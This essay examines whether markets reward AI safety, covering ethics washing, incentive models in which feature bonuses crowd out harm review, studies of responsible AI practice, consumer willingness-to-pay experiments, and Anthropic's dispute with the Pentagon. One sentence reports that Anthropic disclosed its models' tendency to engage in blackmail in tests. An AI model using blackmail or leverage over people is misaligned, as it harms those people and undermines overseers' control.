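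Market share is weaker evidence still. A survey from Menlo Ventures, another investor, gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, ahead of OpenAI at 25% and Google at about 20%. OpenAI disputed the figures. Data from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, also put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Neither source shows why the customers chose Anthropic.

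When buyers explain particular decisions, they mostly talk about performance. Kahn concludes that Claude has won business customers largely because it did better than rivals at the tasks they cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma picked it for one product because the code it wrote was "consistently impressive". Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, found Claude better at spreadsheets and presentations and switched some of its office software to it. Amodei's own case for serving businesses is partly about performance. He argued in 2025 that perhaps 1% of consumers would care if a chatbot's biochemistry improved from undergraduate to graduate level, but that it would matter to a customer such as the drug company Pfizer.

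The two kinds of evidence are consistent if buyers treat safety as a threshold. A hospital might reject every model that fails its security review, then choose the best or cheapest of those that pass. Executives could then truthfully report that customers insist on safety. Competition would push companies below the threshold to meet it, but companies that already pass would gain nothing from being safer unless buyers kept raising it.

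Buyers will pay only so much for any advantage, including safety. Kahn found in late 2025 that most businesses would pay more for even slightly better accuracy on essential tasks, but thought this could change as the performance gap between models narrowed. A few months later, the technology executive Matt Rogers told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* lists both cost and trust among the concerns of business customers, and predicts that a stock market listing will sharpen the conflict between those concerns and investors' demands.

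Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz attributes it to a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to competitors', noting that people disliked several versions of Opus and that Astra, a rival model, was impressive. He also mentions problems with data retention on Fable, which are closer to a trust issue. A reputation for safety evidently didn't make up for a product that customers liked less.

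### Perceived safety and ethics washing

Customers can reward only the safety they perceive. This encourages ethics washing, in which a company claims to behave ethically but doesn't. In the reputation model, such a company charges the price of a safe product while spending only what an unsafe one costs to make.

The more it costs to fake a safeguard, though, the less a company gains by cheating. If convincing evidence of a missing safeguard costs $1.50 to fake, the company in the example saves only 50 cents by cheating instead of $2, so honesty pays once the chance of discovery reaches 5%, rather than 20%. Faking a pass on an outside test that the company can't rehearse is much harder than faking a page of principles, which costs almost nothing.

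Some of Anthropic's conduct would be odd if the company wanted only to appear safe. Amodei said in 2025 that its research into how models work internally had no commercial value for about four years. In an essay quoted by Lockwood, he wrote that the reports published with each model often run to hundreds of pages and take effort that could have gone into "pursuing maximal commercial advantage". Anthropic has also publicised unflattering findings, such as its models' tendency to engage in blackmail in tests. Such disclosures are reasonable evidence of effort, but they don't establish that the safeguards work, and a company can publish its failures and release the model anyway.

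Honest talk about AI's dangers may also put off the wider public. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic's warnings reassure business buyers and investors but make everyone else distrust AI as a whole. By the 1930s, airlines had learned to keep mountains, night flights and maintenance out of their advertisements, because each reminded passengers of crashes. Pan Am nevertheless advertised its security in the 1980s, until a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people.

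Amodei rejects this diagnosis and blames public distrust on the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it promised. The airline comparison also has a limit that Gioino doesn't discuss. Airlines can stay silent about safety because passengers know that regulators inspect the aircraft, but AI companies have no comparable inspector.

### Strangers have no purchases to withdraw

A company's concern for its reputation protects its customers better than it protects anyone else. In the voice generator example, the safe version sells at a loss, so the company has no profit margin to protect by being careful, even if its neglect is certain to be discovered. Many customers also wouldn't leave if they discovered the neglect, because it didn't harm them.

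People affected by an AI product they didn't buy gain some influence when they can hurt the buyer. A job applicant rejected by an AI tool may sue the employer or go to a newspaper. Conscientious customers and employees can also act on behalf of those affected. But this protection is weakest for victims who can't identify the product that harmed them, such as a pensioner fooled by a cloned voice.

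Sometimes a buyer wants to use AI in ways that could harm other people. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

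Anthropic told investors that, whatever the courts decide, the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm", and that other customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned more broadly that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A company that commits to protecting outsiders can thus lose a customer and some of its permission to operate. The refusal may still have won Anthropic other customers and helped it keep staff, but the people it was meant to protect from surveillance had no contract they could have cancelled if the company had given in.

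## Whether measurable targets crowd out ethics inside companies

A company's leaders can want safe products and still not get them, because their employees have limited time and spend much of it on whatever the company rewards. A common claim is that AI developers favour reliability, usability and customer satisfaction over more abstract goals such as fairness. If that is because they care little about fairness, a company could hire different people or train the ones it has. But developers who care a lot about fairness might do the same if their bonuses and promotions depended on the other goals, and then training would achieve little.

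### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of this problem. In its model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some much better than others. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a stronger reward for a measurable task leads the employee to do less of the task that nobody measures. According to Euronews' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom Win Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016), Holmstrom has applied the idea to schools, arguing that teachers' pay should depend not only on test scores but also on teaching skills that are harder to measure, such as creativity.

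Suppose a product team has 100 hours to divide between building features and reviewing them for harm. The company can count finished features, but it can't easily tell a careful review from a hasty one. The team takes some pride in both tasks, and each extra hour on a task means a little less to it than the hour before. After *f* hours on features, the team values another hour on them at 100 − *f* dollars. After *h* hours on review, it values another hour of review at 100 − *h* dollars. Without a bonus, the two values are equal when the team spends 50 hours on each task.

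Now the company pays a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour's worth of finished features. The team moves hours from review to features until

100 − *f* + *b* = 100 − *h*.

Since *h* is 100 − *f*, this gives *f* = 50 + *b*/2. For every extra $2 of bonus, the team spends one hour less on review, and at $100 it does no review.

Whether the company loses by this depends on how much the reviews were worth to it. Suppose an hour of feature work earns the company $300, and *h* hours of review save it 600*h* − 3*h*² dollars in expected losses. Each additional hour of review saves less because the first hours catch the worst problems. The results below leave out pay.

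| Bonus per feature hour | Feature hours | Review hours | Revenue from features | Losses avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | 50 | $15,000 | $22,500 | $37,500 |
| $20 | 60 | 40 | $18,000 | $19,200 | $37,200 |
| $40 | 70 | 30 | $21,000 | $15,300 | $36,300 |
| $100 | 100 | 0 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

Each time the bonus increases, revenue from features rises but the total falls. A manager who sees only the feature revenue would conclude that the bonus is working, at least until the losses appear.

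In the table, the company is assumed to bear all the losses. If half of them fell on strangers, the company's own total would be highest with no review. The same bonus can therefore be a management mistake at one company and fairly accurately reflect what another company wants. Better management could correct the mistake at the first company, but it wouldn't help the strangers harmed by the second.

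The effect also depends on which tasks compete for time. In the earlier example of an assistant that makes phone calls, some tests that catch wrong dates might also catch impersonation. Rewarding reliability would then also encourage some harm review.

A company that wants more review can weaken the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their employees respond strongly to incentives. In the example, the company does best with no bonus, even though it can count features perfectly. The company could also assign review and feature work to different people, so reviewers have no features to finish. This is an argument for a separate responsible AI team, but that team would still need time and cooperation from a product team whose bonus depends on finishing features.

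Rewarding the reviews is harder. An equal bonus for each hour of careful review would restore the 50–50 split, but the company can't tell whether a review was careful. If it pays for each completed review form instead, it will probably get more forms, but not necessarily more careful reviews.

Promotions, praise and instructions from above can have the same effect as a cash bonus. For example, Brockman instructed OpenAI staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and they can estimate the revenue from a new feature much more easily than the harm a review would prevent.

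### Low priority in most studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of whether something like this happens in practice. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise studied people who build AI products. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This count shows how common the complaint is, but not how many hours companies take away from ethics.

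Staffing is a large part of the problem. Companies assign most of their software engineers and data scientists to the core model, which leaves few to test it for fairness or find out why it gives the answers it does. Responsible AI teams are also short of designers and policy specialists, and the ones they employ often lack job security. Existing staff take on work outside their formal roles, which many of the studies link to burnout.

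Product teams usually control both time and money, so people who check for bias or privacy problems are short of both and have to fit into someone else's schedule for building the product. In two recent studies, practitioners said they had done only superficial checks for bias and could have gone deeper with more time. Leaders often resist when employees ask for a check that would cost money or delay a launch.

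Some practitioners said that colleagues avoid responsible AI work for these reasons and choose projects with more resources. The 100-hour example leaves this out because the team's members never change. Over the years, a company that rewards only features may also lose the people who took pride in the reviews, and then removing the bonus would no longer bring the reviews back.

Start-ups have more difficulty than large companies in acting on ethical commitments. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, practitioners in small businesses and start-ups knew they should check their models for bias or make them easier to explain, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. This fits the argument that competition threatens ethics most where margins are thin, and fits less well with the idea that developers neglect ethics because they see no point in it.

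For the Stanford policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners, many of whom worked or had worked for technology companies. Companies gave so much weight to user engagement and model performance metrics that anyone whose proposal might lower them needed irrefutable numbers to support it. Ethics workers rarely had such numbers, because companies had not designed their data systems to measure fairness. One practitioner said that "at the end of the day, quarterly goals will get in the way."

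This is worse than the multitask model implies. In the model, people spend less time on review because nobody pays them for it, but managers could still listen to a good argument for doing more of it. In the companies that Ali and colleagues describe, managers also used the metrics to decide which arguments counted.

Ethics reviews often came when a product was ready for launch, so fixing a problem meant making changes just before a deadline, and product managers often saw the reviewers as a threat to launches and revenue. Frequent reorganisations also separated ethics workers from the colleagues they had persuaded. Some made more progress by presenting their proposals as improvements to product quality. That approach works much better for a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine than for a voice generator that imitates strangers.

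Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only two included controlled experiments, and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. Most teams would say they need more people and more time, and those who agree to an interview about ethics are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. To find out whether targets cause the neglect, researchers would have to compare similar teams with different targets, which they can't do with interviews.

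The studies also provide little evidence about the companies that make the most capable models. Most concern older, predictive AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pressures may differ. About 130 of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia.

Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft. If their employer's interests influenced the review, they would more likely have made the industry look better than it is, so their affiliation is no reason to doubt the main finding. The complaint also comes from engineers, designers, policy staff and managers at many companies over six years. It is reasonable to accept that responsible AI work usually gets less than its practitioners think it needs, but how far measurable targets are to blame is much less certain.

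### Product managers and the reward for shipping

A product manager oversees what a team builds and in what order, so engineers and ethics workers tend to see product managers as the people they have to convince. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers for their own view. The researchers interviewed 25 in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States and Britain, about their use of generative AI.

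One interviewee, referred to as Jae, described almost exactly the problem in the multitask model. Jae wanted a promotion but couldn't get one without releasing a product, because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". This is one person's account of one workplace, but other interviewees also said that rewards for quick, measurable results can conflict with a company's principles.

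In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, while 77% named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. This suggests that a bonus for responsible conduct would not be enough, since many product managers wouldn't know how to earn it. The two obstacles are connected, though, because a company can't measure or reward a goal it hasn't defined.

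What respondents had actually done is more informative than what they saw as obstacles. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy and 38% had asked about a model's limitations. Only 30% had tested for bias, 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. One in five had done nothing on the list. Practices that one person can fit into an afternoon were mostly more common than those that need a team and a budget. (Ethics training, at 43%, is an exception, but employers usually organise it.)

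Smith and colleagues also found that people who reported clear incentives for responsible use were more likely to have carried out the labor-intensive practices, such as audits and bias tests. The link with incentives was too weak to distinguish from chance for protecting privacy and for documenting data and models. The multitask model would predict roughly this pattern, because a task that takes few hours hardly competes with feature work and needs little reward.

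Commitment from leaders, written principles and company policies were associated with more of every practice. The largest association was between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. People with a policy had about 14 times the odds of doing such testing. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that testing was 14 times as common. If 5% of people without a policy did it, odds 14 times as high would correspond to about 43% of people with one. That would still be a striking association, but it doesn't establish that the policy led to the tests. A company may well do both because it takes misuse seriously.

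The product managers mostly described their role as upholding standards that leaders had set, rather than deciding whether an ethical concern should stop a product. Some assumed that another team had already checked the product. One said that there were so many teams and so much bureaucracy before a launch that he trusted his colleagues to have approved it. If engineers leave ethical decisions to product managers, and product managers leave them to leaders or specialists, a product can reach customers without anyone having made the decision.

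Product managers have an obvious reason to say that such decisions belong to someone else. Smith and colleagues did not observe them at work. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees. But the managers' account is consistent with the survey, in which practices they could not carry out alone were rarer and depended more on incentives.

### What developers say they value

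Surveys of developers' priorities give mixed evidence on whether they neglect ethics because they don't value it. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compare different responsible AI goals, and privacy came first in all of them, probably because of privacy law. Pant and colleagues (2024) and Olson and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners ranked fairness and transparency below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility, while Jakesch and colleagues (2022) and Khan and colleagues (2023) found them among the higher priorities.

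The two more recent surveys give some support to the claim that developers prefer reliability to more abstract goals. However, all four surveys mainly compare responsible AI goals with one another. A developer who ranks reliability above fairness is not necessarily putting customers above ethics, since a reliable medical system also prevents harm. All four research teams acknowledge that differences in who took part could explain much of the disagreement.

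Jakesch and colleagues come closest to testing the claim, because they also asked about performance. They compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the American public and with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Practitioners were more willing than the public to put fairness before performance. The public gave transparency, accountability and privacy more weight than practitioners did.

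There is little sign that developers care less about ethics than the people who use their products, but the two groups seem to care about different parts of it. A company that drew its priorities entirely from public opinion might therefore do more for privacy and less for fairness than its own developers would choose. But these developers didn't have to give anything up to rank fairness first in a survey, and they might choose differently when facing a launch deadline.

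In *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) asked about behaviour as well as opinions. They surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, roughly three quarters of whom had experience developing AI. Of that group, 68% said they always or often consider ethics principles in their work, while 12% said they rarely or never do. Privacy was again the principle they considered most. Transparency came second, which is hard to reconcile with the surveys that rank it low.

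Sixty-eight per cent is much higher than the 30% of people in product roles who told Smith and colleagues that they had tested for bias. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap doesn't measure anything. Both figures could still be accurate, because a developer can consider fairness during a meeting, but a proper test may take days that the schedule doesn't include.

Baldwin and colleagues also found that employees of both start-ups and multinational corporations knew less than most about ethics principles, which complicates the view that ethics does worst in start-ups. People in companies with up to five employees or more than 100 were the least familiar with the principles. Very small companies may lack the resources, while large ones may leave the subject to policy teams. A large company can therefore have specialists in responsible AI and many developers who know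 little about it, which would fit what the product managers said about relying on other teams.

In 2022, 40 AI developers from around the world gave interviews about the ethics of their work. In the previous five years, 27 of them had been unsure of the right thing to do with a model or a set of data. When asked where they had gone for help, or would go, 15 named colleagues, nine said there was nowhere, and nobody mentioned an ethics code. Many also described what stood in their way without being asked, most often naming incentives that favoured profit and reputation.

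Many of these developers nevertheless had some power. Seventeen said they could pause a project or withdraw part of it while they investigated a possible harm. Another 13 could take the matter to a manager but not act on their own, and seven had no authority to intervene. The developers described more independence than the product managers did, although junior and senior developers presumably differ a lot. Four of the 40 had been unable to do what they thought was right, and three of those left their team or company as a result. The interviews ended in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT started the current AI race, so developers may find it harder to pause a project now.

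The evidence supports only part of the original claim. AI companies do seem to put product goals ahead of ethical ones when they allocate staff time. But developers' own preferences explain less of this than the claim implies, since many developers say they would do more on ethics if they had the time, staff and authority.

### Oversight without authority

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where a company has formal ethical oversight that hardly affects its decisions. Unlike ethics washing, it need not involve deception. A company can suppress ethics unintentionally, because its reviewers can advise on a launch but not stop it, or because nobody knows who should settle a dispute between the legal, policy and engineering departments.

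Frimpong also describes how faster development leaves less time for review, which can happen without any change in rewards. Suppose a rival's announcement cuts the product team's time from 100 hours to 60, and the features the company has promised need 50. Only ten hours remain for review, even if the company pays no bonus and the team would have preferred an equal split.

The paper applies the idea to four companies. For Google, Frimpong emphasises the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, which the paper counts as dismissals, and the spread of responsibility for ethics across many departments. For OpenAI, the evidence includes the resignations of safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis. Meta had responsible AI structures, but according to Frimpong they often reacted to problems after release. Microsoft had a formal standard and review process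 before the generative AI boom, and conflict over them has been less visible than at the other companies.

These cases are weak evidence that competition causes ethics suppression. Frimpong deliberately chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over ethics or safety. Without a company under less pressure for comparison, we cannot tell whether pressure made the difference. The Microsoft case is especially weak because Frimpong argues only that its reviewers could lose influence under pressure to release products quickly, and does not show that they have.

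Frimpong worked alone from public documents and interviewed nobody, so the paper can't show what happened in the meetings where companies made these decisions. A better test would be to count how many launches a company's reviewers delayed, changed or stopped, and see whether the number fell when a competitor released something new. Companies seldom publish such figures. The concept is still useful because it directs attention to that number rather than to a list of committees and principles, which is weak evidence of influence.

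### Turning ethical work into a target

Responsible AI work also shows signs of progress. In studies from before 2023, Deng and colleagues mostly found work that individuals had started on their own initiative, often after a public scandal. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, regular procedures for testing fairness, and internal databases of failures that users reported. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and audits.

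The researcher Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than surveying different people each time, although 26 people can't represent an industry.

This progress is compatible with the low priority most studies report. A company can hire its first five responsible AI specialists in the same year that it hires 500 product engineers. Studies from 2024 and 2025 mention some improvement in staffing, but practitioners still describe a large gap between responsible AI teams and the teams developing the core systems.

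Given the multitask model, the most interesting change is in documentation. Practitioners used to document their models' limits and failures voluntarily, if at all. Several recent studies found that good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets, and that this motivates them to keep doing it even though it is laborious. Measurable targets can evidently support ethical work when they include it.

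But the model also predicts that rewarding documents may produce many that nobody uses, because a company can check whether a document exists more easily than whether its author thought hard about the risks. Practitioners in several studies fear that their reviews are becoming box-ticking exercises. Companies face a related problem when they train chatbots on users' ratings, which are a better measure of whether people liked an answer than of whether it was good for them.

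Numerical measures of fairness are open to the same abuse. In a 2023 study, Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the measures they picked to argue their model was fair. They did this partly out of ignorance, so training would help. But a team that has to report a good fairness score, and may choose which one, would be tempted to do the same even if it understood the measures perfectly.

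Formal requirements don't help much if nobody has the time or knowledge to meet them. Studies of finance, recruitment and health care found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise. A company that is serious about a new target has to move some working hours to it from the old one.

### What persuades managers

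Practitioners who want more time for responsible AI work have to persuade the managers who set the targets. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners mainly use four arguments: the work can be made easier, it will bring long-term benefits, customers or users want it, and the law requires it or soon will.

Making ethics reviews easier avoids the argument about priorities. If a tool lets a team review a feature in two hours instead of six, the review takes less time from other features, and a manager who cares only about launches has less reason to object. Tools help less when a review is slow because the questions are difficult. A tool can calculate several fairness measures in seconds, but someone still has to decide which is appropriate for a hospital.

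One of the most common arguments practitioners make to their leaders is that responsible AI work supports long-term profit by protecting the brand, keeping customers' trust and avoiding legal trouble. Managers may find this hard to weigh against a launch this quarter, because the benefit is distant and consists largely of avoiding problems.

Making the business case for responsible AI can also backfire. Several studies warn that a company which accepts this work only for its reputation may treat it as branding. Hadley and colleagues (2024) describe companies that adopted ethical practices only where these suited their business interests. Practitioners in many other studies also worried that arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

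Customer interest is more immediate. In studies by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and by Schor and colleagues (2024), work on explainability, which helps people understand why a model gave a particular answer, won more support inside companies once managers saw that customers were asking for it. A customer request gives managers a reason to support ethical work, as the bonus did for features, because it ties the work to a sale they can count.

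This helps only with the protections that customers ask for. A bank may want to know why a model rejected a loan application, if only because it has to answer the applicant. The same bank has less reason to ask whether the model's maker also sells a voice generator that fraudsters use on other banks' customers. An employee who wanted to fix that generator would have no customer request to show the manager.

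## Whether customers pay for ethics

Employees can argue for a safeguard much more easily if customers will pay for it. Researchers measure customers' willingness to pay in two ways. A stated preference is what people say they would choose or pay, in a survey or a hypothetical choice. A revealed preference is what people show they want by buying, using or leaving a product. Survey respondents don't have to spend any money, so stated preferences probably overstate customers' willingness to pay. Revealed preferences are more trustworthy but harder to interpret, because someone who leaves a company may have several reasons.

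### Surveys with a price attached

Much of the evidence comes from choice experiments, also called conjoint analysis, in which people choose between products that differ in several features at once. If people regularly accept a higher price to get a feature, researchers can estimate what it is worth to them.

*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) reports a study in which more than 1,000 Germans chose between personal AI assistants. Respondents preferred assistants that could explain their decisions, but a small extra cost was enough to offset this preference. They hardly cared how much energy an assistant used.

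Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes a study in which 833 Japanese adults chose between AI assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use. Transparency affected their choices most, more than even user satisfaction, which was the study's measure of performance. Energy use mattered less than user satisfaction, although people who tend to think about the long term cared more about it. Yet the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, concluded that cost "remains a strong factor" and that transparency is still a secondary concern for many consumers.

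The German and Japanese results conflict less than they seem to, because a feature's importance in a choice experiment depends on the range of options. Almost any ethical feature will look more important than cost if the monthly cost varies only between $10 and $11, but few will if it varies between $10 and $50. A company therefore can't use a ranking of features to work out how much it could charge for one of them. The German survey also appeared in January 2022, before ChatGPT made AI assistants familiar.

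Dollar figures are more useful to a company. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent saw six pairs of subscription plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in price and in whether people at the company could read the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

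People were about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan if it cost an extra dollar a month. They were 11.6 points more likely to choose a plan that kept human reviewers out of their conversations, a difference worth $11.20 a month in Zou's model. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

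These figures imply that the average user would pay $20.63 a month for all three protections, slightly more than the price of Anthropic's basic individual plan. That is hard to believe, because respondents named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices, more than any other feature, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou also left out the answers in which people chose neither plan, so the figures describe how people choose between plans, not whether they would subscribe. The ranking of the three protections is more believable than the amounts.

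Ignorance may explain some of the gap between concern and payment. More than 80% of respondents worried about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing made a bigger difference than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. As in the lemons problem, people who don't know what a company does with their data can hardly reward a competitor for doing better.

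*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a November 2026 survey about AI agents, measured whether people would pay separately from how much they would pay. People who wanted more automation were more willing to make a one-time payment, and people who trusted AI were more willing to pay monthly. Privacy concern had no clear link with willingness to pay either way, but among people who would make a one-time payment, those with more privacy concerns offered somewhat more. This suggests that customers choose an agent for what it can do, and that some of them might then buy a more private version.

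Apart from lower energy use, nearly everything offered in these surveys protects the buyer, so the surveys provide little evidence about whether customers would pay for safeguards against harm to others.

### Surveys without a price

Other surveys cover a wider range of ethical principles but leave out price. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person imagined using AI for a medical diagnosis, a loan application or a university course, and chose between two systems 11 times. Each system came with four of 11 principles, such as privacy, fairness or sustainability.

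Privacy ranked first, followed by fairness and transparency, with sustainability and solidarity last. The differences were modest. The model predicts that about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity.

People differed widely around that average. Carroll and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by preference. The percentages below, calculated from their results, are the chance that someone would choose a system with the named principle over one with solidarity instead.

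| Group | Share of participants | Privacy | Fairness | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 83% | 55% | 53% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 56% | 64% | 54% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 66% | 63% | 89% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 50% | 51% | 50% |

A careful company could try to sell to the 8% who care most about harm. But the largest group had almost no preferences except a slight one for systems whose makers take responsibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people trust institutions to oversee AI for them. Some may also have clicked at random to collect their payment, since random answers would produce much the same pattern.

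Participants' priorities also varied by setting and country. Avoiding harm became more important in medicine, and fairness came first for loans. Chinese participants gave much less weight than average to privacy and avoiding harm, while Australians gave more. A company that followed its customers' preferences might therefore offer different protections in different countries, even where the risks were the same.

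Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, found stronger support for ethics, but they asked people to judge a government system for detecting tax fraud rather than a product they could buy. In March 2021, 1,099 Germans rated eight versions of the system from 1 to 7. Making the tax authority fully responsible for mistakes raised the rating by an average of 0.8 points. Fairness, privacy and security each added 0.66, near-perfect accuracy added 0.64, and explanations added 0.57. The largest group, 31% of respondents, wanted all the principles and gave low ratings to any system that lacked some of them.

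Another 24% were largely indifferent. The true share may be higher, because Kieslich and colleagues excluded 104 people who gave every system the same rating. If all of them were indifferent, the share would be about 31%.

Respondents are probably this enthusiastic largely because the options have no price. Someone who ticks privacy, fairness and security gives up only other good things on the same list. People also answer differently as citizens than as customers. Anyone can imagine a tax office wrongly accusing them of fraud, but someone buying a chatbot may be thinking mainly about whether it will finish their report on time.

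### Approving of a product and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) describes surveys about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passenger or kill several pedestrians. Most participants thought the moral car was the one that saved more people. In one survey, 76% said the car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. But their preference for buying such a car was not as strong, especially when they imagined their family inside.

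They also disapproved of a law that would require this programming, and said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car under such a law. Regulation may therefore not fix what customers won't pay for. A rule meant to improve safety could lead to more deaths overall if it keeps people from buying self-driving cars that would have prevented many ordinary crashes.

The reluctance has limits. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, and that most car journeys have only one occupant. People seem more willing to accept a risk to themselves than to their children. The dilemma is also unusually harsh, because protecting strangers can mean the death of someone in the buyer's car. Most AI safeguards that protect strangers only cost the buyer a little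 money or make the product refuse an occasional request.

### Experiments with real money

Participants have more reason to answer honestly when they pay with their own earnings. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people shop with an AI's help, which required sharing personal data with it. The data might then leak to a pricing algorithm, which would offer them a worse deal. Later, participants could bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. A randomly drawn price determined whether they got the label and what they paid, so their best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them.

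The label's financial value was 15 coins, or 30 cents. Participants who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, more than the label was worth, and the others bid 13.6. In the second round, 80% of those who bought the label used the AI, compared with 43% of those who didn't. For a company with a credible guarantee, that would mean extra revenue as well as a good reputation.

However, the bids are weaker evidence of concern for privacy. A comparison group faced a random surcharge instead of a leak and bid about as much to avoid it, so most of the demand was for protection from losing money. Privacy did matter to people who learned that their data had leaked, because they raised their bids by about three coins, while people hit by the surcharge did not. Erlei and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee was perfect and the harm immediate, while few real privacy labels are that reliable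 and few real leaks do harm that quickly.

Testing whether buyers will protect others requires a victim who takes no part in the sale. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) used laboratory mice, which would die unless participants gave up money. When people decided alone, 46% let a mouse die for €10. When sellers bargained with buyers over a mouse's life, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less, and in a larger market 76% did. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

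Critics dispute the comparison because the people who decided alone chose once, while those in the market traded over several rounds. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2023) found that repetition alone makes people behave less morally, and that markets do no clear additional damage once both groups repeat the decision. In a larger market, a buyer refused by one seller may also go to another. The product manager uses the same, sometimes valid, excuse when arguing that a fraudster could use an open-weight model anyway.

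*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) is closer to the sale of AI products. Firms in a laboratory market could make a product that harmed a third party or a harmless one that cost more to produce. Many Swiss consumers kept paying extra for the harmless product, even when more sellers competed or consumers had less information. They bought less of it as its extra cost rose. Harmful products were more common in China, although Chinese participants were no more selfish than Swiss ones outside the market. In both countries, people showed less concern for others as consumers than when making a similar decision on their own.

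These results contradict the assumption that buyers never pay to protect strangers. In the earlier voice generator example, a company could break even on the safe version if buyers paid one dollar extra to protect strangers from fraud. Some of the Swiss participants would probably pay it. But they knew exactly whom the cheap product harmed and by how much, which a buyer of a voice generator almost never knows.

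### The Pentagon dispute

When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, it was already a willing military supplier. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said it had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that national security agencies used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

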